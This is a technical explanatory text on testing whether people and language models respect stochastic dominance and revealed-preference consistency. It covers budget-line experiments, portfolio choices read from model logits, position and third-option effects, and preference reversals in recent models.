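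Williams extended the rule to assets with different chances of paying. A bundle is dominated exactly when the chooser buys less of an asset that is at least as likely to pay as the other, costs no more, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. For example, if the first asset pays with probability 0.7 and both cost the same, (60, 40) dominates (40, 60). But if the asset more likely to pay is also more expensive, no bundle on the budget line is dominated, so a tester has to leave such rounds out when calculating a violation rate.

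### Consistency and Afriat's index

Economists usually check budget choices for consistency instead of dominance. They assume that purchases reveal preferences. Someone who buys one bundle when they could have afforded another likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less than the full budget, they like the first strictly more, because they could have bought the other and something extra.

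The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions between such comparisons. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it, if the choices reveal that bundle X is preferred to bundle Y, directly or through a chain of other bundles, then X must have cost at least the full budget in the round when the chooser bought Y.

Suppose a chooser buys the bundle (20, 40) at prices 1 and 2, then (40, 20) at prices 2 and 1. Each time, the chooser spends 100 when the other bundle would have cost 80. The first choice reveals a strict preference for (20, 40) and the second a strict preference for (40, 20), so the choices violate GARP.

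Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, notes that if any reasonable function explains them, an increasing and concave one does too. The function assigns utility to bundles and doesn't have to be an expected utility.

Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over many rounds, so researchers also measure how far they fall short. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, they count a bundle as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget, then find the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example the index is 0.8, because below that level neither bundle counts as affordable when the chooser bought the other. A score of 0.8 means the chooser may have wasted up to 20 per cent of a budget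 through inconsistency.

Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. Suppose a chooser buys (40, 30) at prices 1 and 2, when (60, 20) would also have cost 100. The chooser then buys (60, 20) at prices 1.2 and 1.4, when (40, 30) would have cost only 90. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the first budget by any amount makes (60, 20) unaffordable in that round and removes the violation. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem with probability one, provided the chooser spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. The proof does not cover a model that can see its earlier answers.

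### Adding the mirror image of each choice

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still violate dominance. For example, the choices of an agent that always spends everything on the first asset never contradict each other, because they fit a utility function that values almost nothing except that asset. Its consistency index is therefore 1. But at prices 2 and 1 it buys (50, 0) when it could have had (0, 100), which offers the same chance of a prize twice as large. It makes this kind of mistake whenever the first asset is more expensive, which happens about half the time with random prices.

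An agent that always spends 80 per cent of its budget on the first asset is harder to detect. It buys less of an asset when the price rises, as a sensible investor would, and its index is also 1. Its choice of (80, 10) at prices 1 and 2 is not dominated, but its choice of (40, 20) at prices 2 and 1 is. Its choices are dominated whenever the first asset costs more than the second but less than four times as much. The agent behaves as if heads had a probability of 0.8, although the instructions say that heads and tails are equally likely.

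Both agents fail the combined test. For every choice of (x, y) at prices p and q, the tester adds an imaginary choice of (y, x) at prices q and p, then calculates the index for the real and imaginary choices together. Williams compares his proof to a "mirror" argument about GARP that Choi and colleagues used in 2014.

The test works because, as *Ever since Ellsberg* explains, an increasing utility function respects dominance between equally likely states if and only if it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the payoffs leaves utility unchanged. A chooser with a symmetric utility function would be willing to make every mirrored choice too, so adding these choices cannot create a contradiction. Conversely, if the combined choices satisfy GARP, then by Afriat's theorem some utility function U explains them all. The sum U(x, y) + U(y, x) is symmetric and also explains them.

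The table applies both tests to five choosers, each with a budget of 100 in two rounds.

| Chooser | Prices 1 and 2 | Prices 2 and 1 | Index | Index with mirror images | Dominated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends half on each asset | (50, 25) | (25, 50) | 1 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Spends everything on the first | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Spends 80 per cent on the first | (80, 10) | (40, 20) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 of 2 |
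| Buys twice as much of the dearer asset | (20, 40) | (40, 20) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 of 2 |
| Buys slightly more of the dearer asset | (33, 33.5) | (33.5, 33) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 2 of 2 |

The last row shows why a tester should also report the violation rate. The chooser in that row violates dominance every time but wastes only half a per cent of the budget. A chooser who made one large mistake in 25 rounds would have a low violation rate and a poor score. The combined score can also fall when no single choice is dominated, for example if someone takes more risk when the first asset is cheap than when the second is. The violation rate and both scores can be calculated from the same record of prices and choices.

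### How people do

Williams used his conditions to compare several tasks in one experiment, which produced usable data from 140 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In the budget-line task, the students clicked on a point on a line. In the "budget jars" task, they used sliders to spend a jar of cash on the two assets, and in one version they could keep some of the cash. The other tasks were lists of six choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, based on a design by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. A student who switches back and forth between the two lotteries on a list must have made a dominated choice.

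| Task | Opportunities for a violation | Violation rate | Rate expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| Budget jars, cash can be kept | 1,278 | 10.3% | 38.9% |
| Budget jars, cash cannot be kept | 1,247 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| List of choices in text | 280 | 8.2% | 90.4% |
| List of choices shown as dots on budget lines | 140 | 15.0% | 90.0% |

These rates are far below the roughly 70 per cent that Birnbaum found with his split gambles. They also differ from each other more than they appear to, because each violation in the last two rows covers a whole list, and someone choosing at random would fail nine lists in ten. The students had 9 per cent as many violations as random choosers would on the text lists, compared with 35 per cent on the budget line.

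Most of the budget-line violations were small. Williams counts a violation as major only if it passes a threshold that depends on the prices, the probabilities and the amounts bought. With equally likely states and prices of 1 and 2, the chooser must buy at least 4.2 times as much of the more expensive asset as of the cheaper one. Only 17 of the 263 violations were major. That standard is lenient, since buying 20 units of the cheaper asset and 40 of the more expensive one counts as minor even though it wastes a fifth of the budget. But more than half of the violations were still minor under a much stricter threshold, which at these prices is passed by buying only about 7 per cent more of the more expensive asset than of the cheaper one. Williams concludes that these students were probably aiming for equal amounts and clicked a few pixels away.

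A language model can violate dominance by rounding, much as a person can by misclicking. Suppose it is trying to buy equal amounts of two assets priced at 1 and 2 points, with 100 points to spend. The nearest whole-number split is 33 points on the cheaper asset and 67 on the more expensive one. This buys 33 units of the first and 33.5 of the second, which is technically a violation. A tester can allow for this by setting a small tolerance in advance.

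*Ever since Ellsberg* gives more detailed scores for people on a harder version of the task, with three assets and 50 rounds. Its 154 participants knew that one asset would pay with probability 1/3, but they didn't know how the remaining 2/3 was divided between the other two. More than three quarters of them scored above 0.9 on Afriat's index. Only 44.8 per cent did on the stricter index, which requires a utility function that respects dominance when all three states are equally likely. Twenty participants were perfectly consistent on Afriat's index, but none were on the stricter one.

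Not everyone who fell short had made a mistake, because some people dislike unknown odds and buy more of the asset whose odds they know, even when it isn't the cheapest. The paper describes two such choices that satisfy GARP but together violate dominance under any single set of probabilities. The first requires one unknown state to have a probability below 1/3, and the second requires the other to be below 1/3, but the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. An index that allows for this caution raises the share of participants above 0.9 to 68.2 per cent.

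However, unknown odds do not seem to explain most of the shortfall. In an otherwise identical experiment, 168 people knew that each state had a probability of 1/3, and their scores on the stricter index did not differ significantly. When testing a language model, the tester should state the probabilities so that unknown odds cannot explain a dominated choice.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT and that OpenAI has since replaced. They told it to act as a human decision-maker and split 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds with random prices. They ran this 100 times in each of four domains, for 10,000 decisions in total. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; a payment now and one in a month; money for oneself and for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes.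 The dominance argument applies only to the 2,500 decisions about risky assets, because the two goods in the other domains aren't interchangeable. For example, someone who buys more meat than tomatoes when meat is more expensive may prefer meat.

The comparison group was 347 people from a representative sample of Americans, divided between the standard task and two variations. In the standard risk task, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 95 of 100 runs, and its average index was 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people. Of simulated choosers who picked points at random, 99.9 per cent violated GARP, so the test was not trivially easy.

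Chen and colleagues do not report in the main text how often GPT-3.5 chose a dominated bundle, but the utility function they fitted to its choices gives some indication. At prices of 1 and 2, the fitted values imply buying about 67 units of the cheaper asset and 16 of the more expensive one, well away from the dominated part of the budget line. But the function treats the two assets alike, so it cannot represent a bias towards one of them.

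The other result is the rank correlation between the assets' relative price and the relative amounts bought. A value of −1 means that the chooser always buys less of an asset, relative to the other, as its relative price rises. The average was −0.984 for GPT-3.5 and −0.826 for people. This shows that the model responded to prices, but it doesn't rule out violations of stochastic dominance, because the agent that always spends 80 per cent on the first asset would also score −1.

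A weak correlation, however, is evidence of violations. Suppose each asset is the cheaper one in half of the rounds, and a chooser always buys more of the cheaper asset. The chooser then buys relatively little of the first asset when it is relatively expensive. Even if, within each half, the chooser buys relatively more of the first asset as its relative price rises, the overall correlation cannot be higher than about −0.5.

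Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the same prices in a different form, as the number of points one unit would cost instead of the number of units one point would buy. The average index for risky assets fell from 0.998 to 0.901, and about a third of the runs scored below 0.9. The correlation went from −0.984 to −0.053. Unless GPT-3.5 often bought equal amounts of the two assets, it must have bought more of the more expensive one in many rounds.

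One possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 partly follows the larger number, which marks the better deal in the first wording and the worse deal in the second. It would then do well with the first wording and badly with the second. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that when the format is unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 may fall back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split. An even split of the points can't be the whole explanation, because spending 50 points on each asset always buys more of the cheaper one, never violates GARP and gives a correlation of −1.

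People's scores also fell with the new wording, but by less. In the other variation, GPT-3.5 had to pick one of 11 fixed bundles, and its average index dropped to 0.843. The correlation was −0.589, which could occur with many dominated choices or with none. Raising the temperature or describing the decision-maker as male, female, young or old did not significantly change the index.

### Later models

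*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk task and the task about money for a stranger with four newer models. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study. They again used 25 rounds and 100 runs. In the standard version, each model saw one round at a time along with its earlier answers. Other versions either gave the model all 25 rounds in one prompt or had it choose from 21 fixed splits of the points. The table shows the average index for risky assets.

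| Model | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | Fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, so fixed options did not cause the problems they had caused for GPT-3.5. The two small models did much worse when the format changed. Combining questions to save money can be misleading, as the small models' scores with all 25 rounds in one prompt show.

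Even a score of 1.000 doesn't establish that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 avoided dominated bundles, since any fixed division of the budget would earn the same score. Wang and colleagues could settle this without a new experiment by adding the mirror image of each choice to their existing data. They don't list the wording of the prices among their variations, so their results also don't show whether these models would make GPT-3.5's most revealing mistake.

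The evidence on assigned roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues gave the models different ages, genders, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and none had a significant effect on the index. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent. Andrews also argues that a test with two goods and a limited number of budgets is fairly weak, and that language models could easily be tested with more of both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

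## Twelve language models choosing between portfolios

In the budget task, the models knew what each asset paid on heads and on tails. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models less information. Each question described two portfolios only by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. All twelve models had a perfect score for favouring portfolios with a higher expected return and a lower spread, and Buchanan and Foster concluded that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance". The evidence supports a weaker claim. The score ignores how often a model picks the worse portfolio, and a portfolio with a higher expected return and a lower spread does not always stochastically dominate the other.

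### From raw scores to utilities

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. For two answers, "A" and "B", softmax is the same as the logit formula for noisy choices between two lotteries, and the temperature corresponds to the amount of noise.

Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is equivalent, for any number of tokens, to a random utility model whose noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. They therefore interpret the raw scores that go into softmax as utilities. Anyone with an open-weight model can read these scores directly, whereas economists who study people have to infer utilities from choices.

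The proof applies to every softmax, whatever the question. A model that names the capital of France also has raw scores for the possible answers, but we would not call those scores preferences. The portfolio scores also belong to labels in a particular prompt. A score can count as a portfolio's utility only if it does not depend on whether the portfolio is called A or B, or on which other portfolios are listed. Buchanan and Foster tested whether the scores depend on either.

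### The menus

In each prompt, the researchers asked the model to choose an annual financial portfolio. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the answer and the model had no chance to reason. Expected returns ranged from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent, which gave 170 possible portfolios. The researchers read the raw scores of the seven open-weight models. For most tests of the five private models, they estimated the probabilities by asking each question many times.

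The menus also appeared in mirrored form, with the portfolios swapped between labels A and B. Suppose the better portfolio adds c to its label's score and being listed first adds b. A's score minus B's is then b + c when A is the better portfolio and b − c when B is. Half the difference between these two gaps is c, the position-corrected preference.

The dominance test used 680 prompts for each open-weight model, or 340 pairs of portfolios if every pair appeared in both layouts. One portfolio in each pair had a higher expected return and a lower average squared return, and therefore a lower standard deviation. The monotonicity score for a pair is 1 if the corrected preference favours this portfolio and 0 otherwise.

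Another test asked the model to choose between two identical copies of each portfolio. The score is twice the share of the label it chose less often, so it is 1 if the model splits its answers evenly and 0 if it always gives the same label. A third test added a portfolio C that was worse than both A and B on return and risk. If the odds between A and B change by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f), which is 1 for no change and 0.5 if the odds triple.

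The researchers also fitted a utility formula to each model's answers on other menus, in which neither portfolio was better on both measures. The formula is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. A scale κ converts differences in V into differences in raw scores, so a model with a large κ chooses more decisively.

| Model | Monotonicity | Identical options | Dominated third option | Scale κ |
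|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
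| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

### Why position bias and perfect monotonicity can coexist

When the two portfolios are identical, c is zero and any position bias, however small, determines which label is more probable. When one portfolio is much better, c is larger than b and the model is more likely to pick the better one in both layouts. With c = 6 and b = 1.4, for example, the model picks the better portfolio 99.9 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 99 per cent when it is listed second.

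The open-weight data fit this explanation. In a separate set of menus, the corrected preference averaged 6.1 when one portfolio was better on both measures, 4.2 when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 1.8 when the fitted utilities were equal. The models favoured the same label in both layouts in none of the 1,260 comparisons of the first kind, 14 per cent of the second and 42 per cent of the third. The order of the list therefore determined which portfolio the model favoured in about one in seven trade-offs between return and risk. These figures, from the appendix, contradict Buchanan and Foster's claim in the main text that position bias affects only identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence.

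The bias also varies in size. Qwen 3 14B's score of 0.001 on identical portfolios implies an average gap of more than 7 between the labels, but its average bias on the menus used to fit the utility formula was only 1.4, so the bias must shrink when the portfolios differ. The score on identical portfolios is therefore a poor guide to other choices. Gemma 4 has the lowest possible score, yet position decided only 4 per cent of its trade-offs, the smallest share of any open-weight model. Gemma 2 has a much higher score, 0.797, but position decided 18 per cent of its trade-offs.

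Four of the models repeated the task with instructions to explain their reasoning before choosing, but this did not remove the bias. Dividing each model's average bias by its scale κ estimates the extra expected return that would offset the advantage of being listed first.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
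| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 points | −1.9 points |

The advantage grew in three models and moved to the second option in Qwen 3 8B. All four models are small, so larger ones trained to reason may behave differently.

### What a dominated third option changes

Within a single prompt, softmax ensures that the odds between A and B depend only on their own logits. But a model processes the whole menu before it computes those logits, so adding portfolio C can change them. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17 per cent.

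Part of this difference comes from how decisive the models are. A disturbance of the same size in utility changes the odds more in a model with a larger κ. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in their target scale. As κ rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. Apart from Gemma 2, the seven original open-weight models with higher κ also have lower scores. The private models do not follow this pattern, since Gemini has both the largest κ and the highest score.

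Buchanan and Foster suggest instead that sensitivity to position also makes the odds sensitive to a third option. But Ministral has a strong position bias and a high score on the third-option test, while Gemma 2 has a weak one and a low score. Sampling error also lowers the scores of the GPT and Claude models. If a model's true odds were even in both menus and each estimate came from 50 answers, chance alone would reduce the average score to about 0.84.

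Other tasks show the same sensitivity. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. When the options include "not at all important", a model might give "very important" a probability of 84 per cent and "not very important" 7 per cent. Removing "not at all important", which the model barely uses, might change these to 75 and 15 per cent, cutting the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1.

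Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured the effect in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a preregistered study of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Jev classified texts, so the added options were labels rather than dominated lotteries. Adding one label typically changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. They also read label probabilities directly from Qwen3.5-4B, which is closer to Buchanan and Foster's method, and found that the odds typically changed by a factor of 2 to 3.

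People often favour an option more when a similar but clearly worse one joins the list. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite in Jev, where a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer. Buchanan and Foster's test can't show whether models favour a portfolio more when a similar but dominated one is added, because their score treats increases and decreases alike and their third portfolio is worse than both of the others.

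Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label almost eliminated the influence of the other labels, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. A tester could similarly have a model score portfolios one at a time, but would need to check that the better portfolio still gets the higher score.

A third option is unlikely to reverse an easy choice. With a corrected preference of 6.1, even a fifteenfold change in the odds leaves the better portfolio about 30 times as likely to be chosen as the worse one. Close choices are easier to reverse. When Rajput and colleagues added a label other than a paraphrase, Jev's top answer changed in about 15 per cent of the items on which two labels had been nearly tied. Its overall accuracy hardly changed.

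### What a perfect monotonicity score leaves out

The monotonicity score depends only on which portfolio the model is more likely to choose after position correction. A model that picks the better portfolio 51 per cent of the time therefore scores the same as one that always picks it.

A model can get a perfect score of 1.000 and still often choose the worse portfolio, as the fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B suggest. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, while another has 8 and 30 per cent. Llama's fitted values put the two portfolios' scores only 0.30 apart, so at temperature 1 it would pick the worse one 43 per cent of the time. For Gemma 4, which also gets a perfect score, the gap is 8.7, and it would pick the worse one about once in 6,000 choices. Even on the most one-sided pair the grid allows, 18 and 10 per cent against 2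 and 55 per cent, the fitted values imply that Llama would choose the worse portfolio 18 per cent of the time. These rates are extrapolations, because the researchers left such one-sided pairs out of the fit.

Position correction can also hide wrong choices. If c is 0.5 and b is 1.4, the model favours the first label in both layouts and picks the worse portfolio in 42 per cent of its answers, but the pair still scores 1 because the corrected preference is positive. In the separate check on 1,260 comparisons, always taking the open-weight models' most probable answer would have produced no wrong choices, which rules this out for those models on those menus. Buchanan and Foster report no such check for the five private models.

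The pairs were also easy because the better portfolio had both the higher return and the lower standard deviation, so a model could score 1.000 by comparing only the returns or only the standard deviations. The result shows that the models could compare the numbers and choose the higher return or the lower standard deviation. It provides no evidence that they can find dominance in a list of payoffs and probabilities, as Birnbaum's split gambles require.

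### When a higher mean and a lower spread amount to dominance

Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions, which a mean and a standard deviation do not usually determine. They do if returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) states that, in this case, one portfolio dominates another at second order exactly when its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no higher (with at least one different, under the strict definition used here). This is because lowering the first portfolio's returns by a fixed amount and adding independent noise with a mean of zero produces the second's distribution, and no risk-averse investor likes either change.

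The same reasoning applies to any group of portfolios whose return distributions have the same shape, shifted and stretched by different amounts. *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) cites a 1987 result by Meyer that expected utility within such a group depends only on the mean and the standard deviation. But real portfolios need not share a shape. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* mentions a firm whose cash flows depend on the outcome of a lawsuit. Even if its returns would be normal after either a win or a loss, the mixture of the two distributions is generally not normal.

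Even with normal returns, Buchanan and Foster's pairs involve only second-order dominance. The cumulative distributions of two normal returns with different standard deviations always cross, so neither portfolio gives the better chance of reaching every target. In the example above, the portfolio with a mean of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent has a 3 per cent chance of returning more than 50 per cent. The other, with a mean of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, has an 8 per cent chance. Someone who needs a return that high can reasonably choose the second. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that a risk-seeking chooser may prefer the riskier portfolio, so a wrong answer in their test would not have been the same kind of error as a first-order violation.

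When two lotteries' payoff distributions have different shapes, even second-order dominance may be unable to rank them. For example, it ranks neither lottery above the other if one pays $7.07 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays $1 or $11 with equal probability.

| | $7.07 or nothing | $1 or $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.70 | 5.00 |
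| Average squared payoff | 49.5 | 61.0 |
| Area under the cumulative distribution up to $1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first lottery meets every condition in Buchanan and Foster's test, but it does not dominate the second, because its area up to $1 is larger. A risk-averse person who would be ruined with less than $1 takes the second lottery, which always pays at least that much. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (2021) describes a similar pair with smooth distributions. One has almost twice the mean and 60 per cent of the variance of the other, yet neither dominates at second order.

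### Dominance that the two numbers conceal

A lottery can also dominate another even if it has a larger spread. An even chance of $1 or $3 first-order dominates a sure $1, since it never pays less and may pay more. The gamble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, while the sure dollar has a mean of 1 and no variance. A chooser who scores lotteries by subtracting 1.5 times the variance from the mean gives the gamble 0.5 and the sure dollar 1, and so turns down a chance of $2 more with no risk of getting less. Buchanan and Foster's dominance test could not include a pair like this, because the better lottery has the larger standard deviation.

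The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used such examples in 1969 to attack mean-variance analysis, the standard method for choosing investments by their means and variances. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* illustrates his argument with two tickets, one that pays 25 or −5 with equal probability and another that pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. The means are 10 and 20, and the standard deviations are 15 and 25. Anyone who wants more money prefers the second ticket, so such an investor can't be indifferent between every two assets with these figures. Borch showed how to build such tickets for any two combinations of mean and standard deviation in which both figures differ.

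David Baron replied in 1977 that a chooser who looks only at means and variances must have a quadratic utility function, which rises to a peak and then falls. Borch's examples work only if at least one payoff lies beyond the peak, where extra money lowers utility. Levy and Sarnat had proposed a practical remedy in 1969: discard every first-order dominated option before applying mean-variance analysis. But a model can't do this if its prompt gives only the mean and standard deviation, without the payoffs.

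### Where the fitted utility stops rising

The formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted is quadratic too. Since σ² + μ² is the average squared return, V is the expected value of the utility function

u(x) = x − βx²,

where x is the return. This function peaks at x = 1/(2β) and falls from there on.

The largest β in the main results is Ministral's 0.0114, which puts the peak at a return of about 44 per cent. The researchers entered returns in the formula as percentages, so 12 per cent was 12, not 0.12. (With decimals, β would be 1.14 and the peak 0.44, which is the same return.) Taken literally, the fitted function assigns lower utility to higher returns once they pass about 44 per cent. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* points out that avoiding this problem requires every possible payoff, not just the expected return, to stay below the peak.

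The grid of portfolios includes cases where a model could prefer a dominated portfolio. A portfolio that returns −25 or 45 per cent with equal probability has a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 35 per cent. Raising the better outcome to 55 per cent raises the mean to 15 per cent and the standard deviation to 40 per cent. The second portfolio first-order dominates the first, but Ministral's fitted utility is −5.1 for the first and −5.7 for the second, so a model with these preferences would slightly favour the dominated portfolio. The prompt would show only the means and standard deviations, which could also describe other returns for which preferring the first is reasonable. To find out whether the model makes a real mistake, a tester would have to list the payoffs and probabilities and ask again.

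The 44 per cent peak also depends on the prompt's wording. Under two other prompts with the same information, Ministral's β fell to about 0.0043 and the peak moved to about 115 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, β varied sixtyfold across prompts, from 0.00015 to 0.0091, whereas it varied less than fourfold across the twelve models under the main prompt. Every estimate was positive, so the finding that the models dislike risk held across the prompts.

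The peak matters more when someone trains a model to use such a function. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with β set at 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus not used in training. With β at 0.0045, utility peaks at a return of 111 per cent. An investor who wants a cautious agent could avoid the peak by using exponential utility, 1 − e^(−kx), which is concave and always rises. If returns are normally distributed, this function ranks portfolios by μ − kσ²/2, so the ranking is just as easy to calculate from the mean and standard deviation.

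## Dominance checks through selling prices and lists of sure amounts

The twelve language models that chose between portfolios saw both options in the same prompt, so they could compare the numbers directly. Two indirect tests prevent this by presenting each lottery separately. The chooser either puts a price on each lottery or compares it with a list of sure amounts. Either test can reveal a violation of dominance even if no question offers a dominated option.

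### Pricing each lottery separately

The tester asks for the lowest price at which the chooser would sell a lottery, then asks the same question about a second lottery in a new session. An accurate answer is the lottery's certainty equivalent. If one lottery dominates the other, the chooser violates dominance by giving it a lower price.

Lottery A pays $0, $50 or $100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and lottery B pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The chooser's attitude to risk changes the selling prices of the two lotteries but not which price is higher.

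| Utility of a payoff | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| Its square root | $42.70 | $30.60 |
| The payoff itself | $55.00 | $45.00 |
| Its square | $65.20 | $57.00 |

A has the higher price in every row, but a chooser who is cautious when pricing A and reckless when pricing B can price B higher.

Language models may well value amounts differently in separate sessions. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how they would feel about various outcomes. When each outcome appeared alone, every extra dollar added less to the rating than the one before. When models could see earlier ratings, or saw all the outcomes in one prompt, the ratings rose almost in a straight line.

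Random variation is also a bigger problem for prices than for direct comparisons. Suppose a model's prices for A and B average $55 and $45, with a standard deviation of $10 each. A single price for B then exceeds a single price for A 24 per cent of the time. For Birnbaum's gambles I and J, whose expected values are 40 cents apart, a standard deviation of only $1 reverses the prices 39 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore compare averages over many answers and decide in advance how to count ties, since a model that rounds may give both lotteries the same price.

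### When people's prices contradict their choices

A 0.8 chance of $10 and a 0.2 chance of $40 both have an expected value of $8, and neither dominates the other. Given two gambles like these, people often choose the one with the likelier prize but ask a higher price to sell the one with the larger prize, a pattern called preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces research on it to a 1971 paper by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, and credits Grether and Plott with making it popular in economics in 1979.

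Suppose someone chooses the likelier prize, but prices it at $7.50 and the larger prize at $10. The answers form a cycle:

- the likelier prize is better than the larger prize;
- the larger prize is as good as a sure $10;
- a sure $10 is better than a sure $7.50;
- a sure $7.50 is as good as the likelier prize.

Each step is reasonable on its own, and only the third depends on dominance. To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up the assumption that more money is better, that preferences are transitive, or that prices and choices express the same preferences.

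In people, the last of these is the most likely cause. Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) showed that intransitive choice is not the main cause of the phenomenon, and found a high degree of regularity within choice tasks and within valuation tasks. People seem to follow one fairly orderly procedure when they choose and a different one when they price. The disagreement also has a typical direction. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that, in 80 per cent of comparisons, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied.

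### Choices and prices from four language models

In a preregistered experiment in May 2026, a researcher tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for preference reversal. In 28 pairs of gambles, one gamble offered a more likely prize and the other a larger one. In another eight pairs, included as dominance checks, one gamble dominated the other.

For each of 36 pairs, the researcher asked three questions in separate sessions, one for a choice and two for selling prices. The researcher used three wordings of each question and ran each wording ten times at both the lowest and the highest reasoning setting of each of four models, for a total of 25,920 calls.

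Let c be the share of choices in which the model picks the likelier prize, and v the share of price comparisons in which it gives that gamble the higher price, with ties counted as half. The disagreement rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

Suppose a model chooses the likelier prize in 80 per cent of trials, but prices it higher in only 30 per cent, lower in 60 per cent and equal in 10 per cent. Then c is 0.8, v is 0.35 and the disagreement rate is 59 per cent. Random variation in the answers could account for part of that. But however we match the choices with the prices, they must disagree at least 45 per cent of the time, which is the difference between c and v.

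The table shows the average results for the main wording, which gave probabilities as decimals.

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likelier prize, priced the larger one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the larger prize, priced the likelier one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

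A total of 48.4 per cent means little by itself, because a model that answered at random would score 50 per cent. The other rows are more informative. At both settings, the disagreement ran in the typical human direction at least four times as often as in the opposite one. The minimum is also too high for chance, since random answers would give an average minimum of about 16 per cent with ten choices and ten prices for each gamble.

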